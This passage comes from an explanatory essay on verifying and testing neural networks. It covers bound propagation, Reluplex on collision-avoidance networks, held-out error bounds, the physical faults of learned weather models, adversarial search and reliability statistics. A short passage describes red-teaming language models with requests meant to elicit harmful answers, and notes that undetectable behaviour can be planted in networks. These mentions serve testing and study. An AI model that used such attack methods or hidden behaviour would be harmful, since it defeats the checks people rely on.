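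The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, for which z ranges from a negative limit l to a positive limit u. On a graph, the ReLU runs flat along the axis from l to 0 and then climbs diagonally to the point (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) never falls below this graph. From below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. In symbols:

```
α·z  ≤  max(0, z)  ≤  u·(z − l)/(u − l),     for any α from 0 to 1
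```

CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with this pair of lines and carries on substituting.

One of Urban's examples shows how this can settle a question that intervals can't. Her network classifies an input as A or B, depending on which of two outputs is larger. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. After substitution through the stable neurons, the outputs are

```
A = 1.5·s + 2 − 2·r
B = r
```

where s = x1 + x2 and r = max(0, s − 1). To prove that the answer is always A, the verifier has to show that A is always larger than B. With intervals, s lies in [0, 2] and r in [0, 1], so A could be as low as 0 and B as high as 1, and the proof fails. But A is only 0 if s = 0 and r = 1, which can't happen together.

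Since s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the upper line gives r ≤ 0.5·s. Substituting this into the formula for A gives A ≥ 0.5·s + 2, which is at least 2, while B is at most 1. So the network's answer is A for every input in the square. A result like this proves *local robustness*, which means the answer doesn't change for any input within a small distance of a given one.

To choose the slope of the lower line, Urban's slides use 0 if the negative part of the range is at least as long as the positive part, and 1 otherwise. Neither slope is always good. For example, max(0, z) − z/2 with z between −1 and 1 equals half the absolute value of z, so it is never negative. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower limit of −0.5, but a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0.

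An improved method, α-CROWN, therefore searches for a good slope for each neuron, using the same kind of gradient steps that train networks. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best slopes, and a poor search gives looser limits. The limits are still correct, though, because the inequality is true for every slope between 0 and 1.

### Splitting into cases

Even the best lines may be too loose to decide a property. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that illustrates this well. It has two inputs between 0 and 1:

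```
output = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)
```

Suppose the specification says that the output must not exceed 2.1. The true maximum is 2, so the network meets it. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3. The linear method gives a tighter limit, because the first neuron is stable and the upper line for the second is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Adding this line to the first neuron's output gives 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5, still too high to prove that the network meets the specification.

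We can solve this by considering the two sides of the bend separately. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged and the output is 2·x1. If x1 is smaller, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, which proves the property.

This strategy is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates limits for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by fixing the sign of an unstable neuron's input or by dividing the range of one network input, and repeats this on each part. Once the sign of every unstable neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear in each case and the verifier can find an exact answer. The method is therefore complete as well as sound, but with n unstable neurons it may have to examine 2^n cases.

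Branch and bound can also show that a property is false. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network whose output must never be below −2.5. The verifier can't rule out a violation, and it returns an input as a possible counterexample. Running the network on that input shows that it is a false alarm. The verifier then splits the problem on the sign of one ReLU and gets a false alarm in each half. It splits each half again, making four cases. Two satisfy the property, and a third gives another false alarm. In the fourth, the returned input does violate the property, so the search ends.

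The order of the search matters when a counterexample exists. Zhang and colleagues first examine the cases that seem most likely to contain one, and report speedups of up to 80 times on networks that classify small colour photographs. If the property is true, the order matters much less because the verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every case.

There is a catch in combining splits with linear bounds. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026), these bounds treat each neuron separately, so they don't automatically make use of what a split has established. Take the case above in which x1 is smaller than x2, and suppose a later neuron needs an upper limit on x1 − x2. The ranges of the inputs allow a value of 1, although in this case the difference is always negative. A method called β-CROWN brings in the missing fact by adding a multiple of a quantity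 that can't be negative here, namely x2 − x1:

```
x1 − x2  ≤  (x1 − x2) + β·(x2 − x1),     for any β ≥ 0
```

With β = 1 the right-hand side is zero, which is the best possible limit. As with the slopes, any permitted β gives a true statement, so the computer can search for a good β by gradient steps.

The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods, and it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, so it can calculate limits for thousands of cases at once. Much of its speed comes from hardware and software developed for training networks.

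### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success of this approach came before α,β-CROWN and involved ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the system's original form, a look-up table covering 120 million situations. Seven quantities define each situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation, the table holds a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

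Even after engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes. A phone can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the table had to be under about 120 megabytes to fit on the older hardware.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. It used 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the table's situations, but it was 50 times slower. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so each network needed only five inputs. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table (1.45 versus 1.47 per 10,000 encounters), though it reversed the direction of its advice more often. As they pointed out, simulations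 can't guarantee that a network behaves correctly in every possible state.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to provide such guarantees for an early set of the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Their program, also called Reluplex, tries to prove a property by searching for an input that violates it. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property is true.

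Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows these values to violate the ReLU relation. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the output is at least 0.5.

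- Every variable starts at 0. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, which also raises the first neuron's "after" value to 0.5.
- That neuron's "before" value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 as well.
- The "before" value has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
- The second neuron's "before" value has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its "after" value is already 0, as it should be, and the search ends with x = 0.5.

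The algorithm never had to split into cases according to which side of the bend either neuron was on. It does so only when it has had to repair the same neuron several times. In the collision-avoidance networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. On eight simple test queries with a limit of four hours each, none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

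Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that they actually wanted the networks to have:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are good) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
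| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties about particular regions, such as a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
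| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total. They also used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee.

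Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violate a single property. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate a turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the specification needed correcting.

The remaining counterexample, for the last property in the table, revealed a real fault. Reluplex found a situation in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the look-up table. This confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown signs of, and the planned fix was to retrain the network.

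The properties are also narrower than they sound. "Straight ahead and approaching" means that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of dead ahead, and flying almost directly towards the other aircraft. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second and the other aircraft's is at least 980, so the two would meet in less than a second. The proof covers all of the infinitely many situations within these limits, but it doesn't cover an intruder 1,900 feet away.

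### Why this task suited proof

Each network has only five inputs, so splitting the input ranges is practical. The inputs are also physical quantities, so a person can describe "the intruder is straight ahead" with a few inequalities about distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write similar inequalities on pixels for "there is a cat in the picture".

The engineers also knew what the network should compute, because the table gives a score for every advisory in 120 million situations. They could therefore tell that the last counterexample was a mistake, and they had the right answers for retraining.

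Even so, a network that agrees with the table isn't necessarily safe. For situations between the table's entries, the original system uses the nearest entry, while a network's output changes smoothly. Julian and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which the networks raised the alarm seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. A network that matched the table perfectly would have given the same late warning. None of the ten properties covers whether aircraft that follow the advice will avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

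## The case for measured error on held-out data

The collision-avoidance engineers had a table with an answer for each of 120 million situations. Most people who train networks have only a collection of examples, but they can still measure how often the network is wrong. They set some examples aside before training, then run the trained network on these held-out examples and compare its outputs with the right answers.

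Measuring error on held-out data requires no specification beyond the answers in the data. It works as well for a network with a trillion weights as for one with seven, because the tester never looks at the weights. It also compares the network with the world rather than with someone's description of acceptable behaviour, which can be wrong, as one was for the collision-avoidance networks. Very different systems can be scored on the same scale, so people can compare a network directly with a simulation that does the same job.

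### How much a held-out sample proves

Suppose a network mislabels 300 out of 10,000 held-out photographs, an error rate of 3%. The standard 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

```
0.03 ± 1.96·√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000)  =  0.03 ± 0.0033
```

or 2.7% to 3.3%. The true error rate here is the average over all the photographs that the same source could supply. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh photographs, about 95% of their intervals would contain it.

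That formula is a good approximation for large samples, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict guarantee. For n independent examples, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). If we accept a 5% chance of being wrong, t is 0.0136 for 10,000 photographs, so the true rate lies between 1.6% and 4.4%.

Neither formula contains the number of weights or pixels, so ten thousand photographs are enough whatever their resolution. This is a great advantage over a grid of test points. However, the sample bounds only the average error, not the uniform error that a grid bounds.

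The guarantee also has two conditions. The first is that developers must not use the held-out examples to make choices. If they try 1,000 networks on the same photographs and keep the best, that network's score is partly luck. The correction for this is fairly small. The 2 in Hoeffding's inequality becomes 2,000, and the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points to 2.3.

The other condition is that the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Researchers call a difference between the two distributions *distribution shift*, and no formula based on the test sample alone can correct for it.

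### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a demanding test of this approach because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days, and the alternative is a physics-based simulation that scientists have improved for decades.

FastNet (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) is a typical learned model. It takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and outputs the change over the next six hours. Adding this change to the current state gives the next input. Dunstan and colleagues trained the network on data from 1980 to 2020, used 2021 for validation during development, and reported results for 2022. Splitting by date matters because one day's weather resembles the next, so a random split would put near-copies of the test days into the training data.

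Both the training data and the right answers usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis. This is a record of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations. The usual score is the root mean square error:

```
RMSE = √( average over grid cells of (forecast − reference)² )
```

The average counts each cell in proportion to its area, since the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

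Learned weather models do very well on this measure. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based system, the IFS, on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). The IFS belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which then built its own learned model, AIFS. Dunstan and colleagues describe AIFS as the first to beat the IFS on every variable.

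Forecasters also want to know how uncertain a forecast is, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, using an error score that compares the whole spread of forecasts with what happened. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's error was 25% lower than the IFS's, and WeatherGen's was 17% lower. A standard statistical correction lowered the IFS's error by 14%, so a simple adjustment to the physics-based forecasts achieves part of the same improvement.

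Forecasting centres now run learned models daily. ECMWF has run its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS, since February 2025. *AICON* (2026) describes the learned global model that Germany's weather service runs operationally, with a 13-kilometre grid spacing. These models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physical modelling.

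### From average error to uniform error

A network with a small average error can still have a very large error on some inputs. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) worked out how many examples are needed to rule this out.

In their setting, the function to be learned is itself a ReLU network, so a perfect answer exists. It has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and L layers of at most 3d neurons. No weight is larger than c in size. A training method sees the function's exact output at m inputs and must then reproduce it. Suppose the method has to work for every such function, with an error of at most 1/1024 on every input. Then it needs at least

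```
m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))
```

examples. For 15 inputs, 7 layers and weights of at most 2, this comes to about 10^160. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If only the mean squared error has to be small, the number of examples grows polynomially with d, which is manageable.

The proof uses narrow spikes. Three ReLUs are enough to make one on a single input:

```
max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − a − w) + max(0, x − a − 2w)
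```

This function is zero up to a, rises to a height of w, returns to zero at a + 2w, and stays there. Later layers can multiply the height, which is why c and L appear in the bound.

Dividing each of 15 axes into 10 parts cuts the space of inputs into 10^15 boxes, and a trillion examples leave at least 99.9% of them empty. Suppose one function is zero everywhere and another is zero except for a spike inside an empty box. The two functions agree on all trillion examples, so a training method must give the same answer for both, and for at least one of them that answer is wrong by at least half the spike's height at the spike's peak. But a spike of height 1 in a single box adds less than 10^−15 to the average error.

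Choosing the examples cleverly doesn't avoid this problem, because the theorem also covers methods that pick each new input after seeing the earlier outputs, and methods that pick inputs at random. A held-out test only adds more examples, so it can miss a spike for the same reason. Bound propagation can do better because it uses the network's weights, but it can only reveal a spike in the network, not in the function the network was meant to learn.

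Berner and colleagues also show that the effect occurs in ordinary training. They trained a network on 1,000 examples of a wavy function with one input, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They also did 8,640 training runs in which the target functions were networks with random weights and one or three inputs. The largest errors were again well above the average ones. In one case with 100 examples, the largest error was about 11 times the average because the target had spikes that fell between the examples.

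The theorem applies only to ReLU networks. It is a worst-case result, meaning that every training method fails on at least one function in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such functions are typical. The exponential growth may also appear only when the required error is very small.

Most importantly, the theorem assumes that we know only that the target is a network of a certain size. Knowing more can change the answer. For example, if we know that the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than 1,000, then 1,000 exact examples determine it everywhere. In practice, people often know something useful, such as that the target is smooth, but can't state it precisely enough to guarantee anything.

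The physical laws of the atmosphere are known, so researchers can check whether learned models with good average scores also make predictions consistent with those laws.

### What the error score misses

One problem with mean squared error is that it can favour a forecast of something that never happens. Suppose a storm will hit one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances, and raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. A forecaster who picks one town and predicts the full increase there is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, for a mean squared error of 200. A forecaster who predicts an increase of 10 in both towns is always wrong by 10, for a mean squared error of only 100. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to output an average of the possible outcomes.

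Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured this blurring and other departures from physics. They took one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020 from five models and compared it with ERA5. The results on the tenth day include these:

| Model | Finest scale kept (km) | Water drift (% per day) | Excess wind imbalance (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFS (physics) | 112 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
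| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 315 | +0.02 | −0.50 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 505 | −0.27 | 1.76 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 1,127 | +0.18 | 2.08 |
| FuXi (learned) | 3,128 | not available | 28.79 |

The first column gives the size below which features of the wind in a forecast have less than half the energy they have in ERA5. It comes from the wind's spectrum, which shows how much energy belongs to features of each size. For GraphCast the size was 320 kilometres after 12 hours, so most of the detail disappears as the network's outputs are fed back in as inputs.

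Water drift is the rate at which the total water content of a model's simulated atmosphere departs from the trend in ERA5. The atmosphere gradually dries in Pangu-Weather and becomes moister in GraphCast.

The last column gives how much further each forecast departs from geostrophic balance than ERA5 does. Away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air, so the pressure pattern largely determines the large-scale wind. Real winds depart from this balance somewhat, which is why ERA5 is the baseline. By day ten, the relationship between wind and pressure in FuXi's forecasts no longer matches that in ERA5.

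A physics-based model can be less consistent than a learned one. The IFS lost total energy at 0.010% a day, compared with 0.002% for GraphCast. ERA5, the reference, doesn't conserve everything perfectly either, and Kasteleyn and colleagues found that one of their rankings changed when they used a different reference. The clearest result was that NeuralGCM, a hybrid, stayed stable on nearly every measure. It combines networks with a conventional solver for the equations of motion, so part of its physics comes from the solver rather than from training. It costs about six times as much to train as a purely learned model.

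Forecasts of one storm show how this can matter to a forecaster. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) compared two models' forecasts of Poly, which struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. One was Bris, a learned model with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres over northern Europe, and the other was a physics-based model at the same resolution. Bris had the lower root mean square error for wind speed. But its six-hour forecast put the strongest wind at the height of the storm at 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 in the physics-based forecast and 26.4 in the reference. Its thirty-hour forecast underestimated the winds around Amsterdam by at least 10 metres per second.

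Bris also broke geostrophic balance far more than the physics-based model did, and increasingly so at longer lead times. Most of the imbalance disappeared when Pasquini and colleagues averaged Bris's output over squares of 13 by 13 grid points, so they conclude that fine-scale noise caused it. The large-scale forecast was sound, and Bris placed the storm's centre within about 17 kilometres of its true position, compared with 14 kilometres for the physics-based model.

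Developers can reduce some of these faults by training against a different measure of error. Dunstan and colleagues added a penalty for having too little or too much energy at each scale, and another for errors in how quickly the fields change from place to place. With both penalties, FastNet's squared error stayed almost the same, but the fine-scale structure of its forecasts became much more realistic. Anyone who judged the two versions by squared error alone would have missed a difference that forecasters care about.

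### Evidence that the networks respond physically

Researchers have also tested directly whether a network behaves physically, by giving it situations with a known outcome. The best-known early example is *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023), which tested Pangu-Weather in four idealised experiments. One applied steady heating to the tropics, another disturbed the balance between wind and pressure to see how the balance recovered, and the other two set off a mid-latitude storm and a hurricane. Each began with a local change, because physics limits how quickly its effects can spread. In all four, the response was realistic at least in its general form, although ordinary training data contain nothing like these set-ups.

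*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports a newer test of four models. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers replaced one quantity, such as temperature, with its true values and checked whether the forecasts of the other quantities improved. They should improve, because these quantities constrain each other in the real atmosphere. Two of the models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. Both were foundation models, which developers train for many purposes at once. The other two did less well.

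Blurring may also explain some apparent faults. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compared the geostrophic balance of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather with that of ERA5. The models looked more balanced than ERA5, ArchesWeather considerably so. When the researchers smoothed ERA5 to the level of detail each model retains, most of the difference disappeared.

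These results make it hard to argue that learned models only match patterns, but they don't establish that the networks have learned the laws of physics in general. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Indiana University, reports that most of the models it tested produced at least one physically unrealistic feature. The few successful experiments also cover only a small part of what the atmosphere can do.

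### Moving the Earth and warming the oceans

A network could score well on held-out weather data by learning separate rules for separate places. FastNet, for instance, could do this because its inputs include latitude and longitude. Testing on another year wouldn't expose such rules, because the terrain at each location stays the same.

*Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models* (Höver, Klöwer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests of whether a weather model has learned only physics. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a forecast should not depend on how someone labels the map. The first test swaps north and south in all the input data, including the land and the oceans, and makes the matching changes needed to keep the physics consistent. The second swaps east and west, and the third rotates everything by 180 degrees of longitude. If the model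 has learned only physics, undoing the change in the new forecast should give the original forecast, apart from rounding error.

None of the models Höver and colleagues tested passed. Both purely learned models and hybrids gave poor and unphysical forecasts. The researchers conclude that the networks have probably learned statistical relationships tied to particular locations. This may be harmless for tomorrow's forecast, because the models won't be used to forecast weather on a mirrored Earth. It matters more for climate projections, because melting ice and warmer seas change the conditions at each location.

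*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes three networks that differ only in how they represent position and wind direction. They performed about equally well on the grid used in training, which covers the globe with the six faces of a cube, so an ordinary held-out test would have rated them as nearly equal. The researchers then rotated the grid by 45 degrees relative to the Earth. In the network that used a standard way of representing position, the error in humidity nearly tripled after three hours, and rainfall in the tropics rose by 75%. The network designed for the sphere showed only weak artefacts.

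Warming is another kind of distribution shift. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned climate models, tested them with the sea surface warmed by 2 and 4 degrees. Physics-based models and theory predict that the air over the sea will warm by about as much as the water, and the air over land by more. Two of the learned models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close. ArchesWeather and a related model didn't produce the extra warming over land. In three others, even the air over the sea warmed too little. The models' sources of training data overlap heavily, so good performance on recent weather wasn't enough to predict which models would respond correctly.

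The networks also give no warning when an input makes no sense. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, used a model that fills in the 66 hours of weather between a given start and end. As a stress test, they set the start to a Texas heatwave in August 2011 and the end to the Texas freeze of February 2021. The model generated a transition from summer to winter in under three days, with no sign that anything was wrong.

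### Record-breaking heat

Weather records are a natural test of whether a good average hides failures that matter, because a record is more extreme than anything in the earlier data for that place and time of year. In 2026, the climate researcher Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models predicted record heat, cold and wind better than learned models did. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts this result with earlier work in which learned models had a slight advantage on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

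Wessel and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. A network trained on squared error outputs an average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. A single run of a physics-based model can be extreme because it is just one possible outcome. To compare forecasts of the same kind, they used the learned and physics-based ensembles described above. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

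Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based IFS ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Statistical correction lowered the IFS range to between 9% and 16%, so by this measure the corrected IFS did about as well as the other two. It did worse on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For records forecast three days ahead, the improvement over the uncorrected IFS's Brier score was 24% for WeatherNext2, 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the corrected IFS.

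*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record levels.

The results depend heavily on the choice of reference, however. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast, which is more detailed than ERA5. ECMWF's estimate contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases are in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their lead, and at some hours the IFS had the better Brier score for records. The learned models did better again, by 7% to 19%, when scored against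 measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although about half of the station records were still hotter than every learned forecast.

On this evidence, the average scores did not obscure a general failure on record heat, at least for current ensembles. But the test for records is also an average. It covers one variable in a single year, and one heatwave can account for a great many of its cases. Tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall are rarer, so a year of forecasts may contain too few for a similar comparison.

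## The case for searching for failures

Rare failures may never turn up in a random sample, so some testers search for them deliberately. These testers trust a system to the extent that it survives determined attempts to make it fail. Most of their methods require only that they can run the system and recognise a bad output.

### How testers look for failures

The simplest method is to try random inputs, which works well if failures are common. The two-neuron network from the first section exceeds its error limit of 0.01 on only about one input in a thousand, so a hundred random trials would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

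Testers can also build cases they expect to be hard, such as the impossible jump from a heatwave to a freeze that Lin and colleagues gave their weather model. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Hand-built cases make good use of what people know about the world, but they cover only the failures somebody thought of.

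Gradient search finds hard cases automatically. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

Suppose a search of the two-neuron network starts at x = −7.3, moves by 1 at a time, and halves its step whenever a move fails to raise the error. It finds a counterexample near x = 0, where the error is largest, in fewer than 20 runs of the network. A search that starts anywhere above 0.5 moves away from the fault, because the error also rises slowly as x increases. It stops at x = 10 with an error of 0.0038, which is too small to break the rule. Testers therefore repeat the search from several random starting points. Ten searches would all miss the fault only about once in 1,700 attempts, while the same 200 or so runs on random inputs would miss it more than 80% of the time.

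The advantage grows with the number of inputs. A well-known version of the method changes every input by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error:

```
new x = x + ε·sign(gradient of the error at x)
```

Suppose a score adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If ε is 0.01, random changes mostly cancel and typically move the score by 0.014. Changes that all push the score in the same direction move it by 0.39, which is 28 times as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels. This is why a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's answer, even when random noise of the same size has no effect. Verifiers often search for such changes before attempting a proof, since a counterexample shows that no proof exists.

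In red-teaming, people act as attackers. For a language model, experts write requests designed to draw out a harmful answer. They can also have another language model write thousands of requests, score the replies and rewrite the requests that came closest to succeeding. Gradient search is harder to use here because words can't be changed by small amounts.

### One failure and many passes

A single counterexample refutes a property that is supposed to hold for every input, but passing tests prove the property only if they cover every possible input. Designing better tests doesn't always help, since theoretical work shows that someone can plant behaviour in a network that no efficient test will find.

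Testers can make a weaker claim, which is that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the absence of failures, gives a much looser limit of 7.8% for the same 300 trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 470 trials to support the same 1% limit.

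### A billion hours

The rule of three requires impractically long tests when a failure could kill people. To show that a system fails less than once in 10^9 hours, testers need about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked at NASA, where a typical requirement was a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a flight of one to ten hours. A probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight means an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

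They then considered two possible solutions. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

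One way to make software more reliable is to have three teams each write a version of the program, then use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should almost never fail together. However, programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Short tests can't show whether a particular set of versions fails independently. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Neural networks trained on the same data also tend to make the same mistakes.

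Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the reliability people can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

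Testing takes less time when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 months of testing for the same requirement. Many networks run fast enough to benefit, but the tester also has to know whether each answer is right. Some researchers hope to avoid the wait by estimating the probability of a rare output from the network's weights.

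All these figures, like the margins for held-out data, depend on assumptions about the trials, and a long list of passes can hide a false assumption.

- *The trials are independent.* Suppose 300 driving tests consist of 30 scenes, each repeated ten times with the car in a slightly different place. If the ten versions of a scene always pass or fail together, there are really only 30 trials, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%.
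- *The trials come from real use.* If 5% of real driving is in rain and every test was in dry weather, the tests allow a failure rate of about 6%, because the car might fail every time it rains.
- *The failure rate stays the same.* A software update can change it, and strictly speaking the count then starts again from zero.

Because of the second assumption, the rule of three also doesn't apply to red-teaming. Experts choose their attacks because they are unusual, so 300 unsuccessful attacks do not show that ordinary users will meet a failure less than 1% of the time, or limit how often a better attacker would succeed. Confidence after a determined search depends on judging how good the searchers were. Testers can partly check this by planting faults and counting how many the searchers find, but the real faults may be harder to find than the planted ones.

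### Waymo's 271 million miles

Measurement works well for driverless cars because the failures that matter are common enough to count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human drivers' 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile.

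Chance can't explain a difference this large. The lower rate means about 183 injury crashes, and the usual margin of error for such a count is 1.96·√183, or about 27. Waymo's true rate is therefore probably between 0.58 and 0.77. Even for serious crashes, the count is about 3, compared with an expected 58.

The reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
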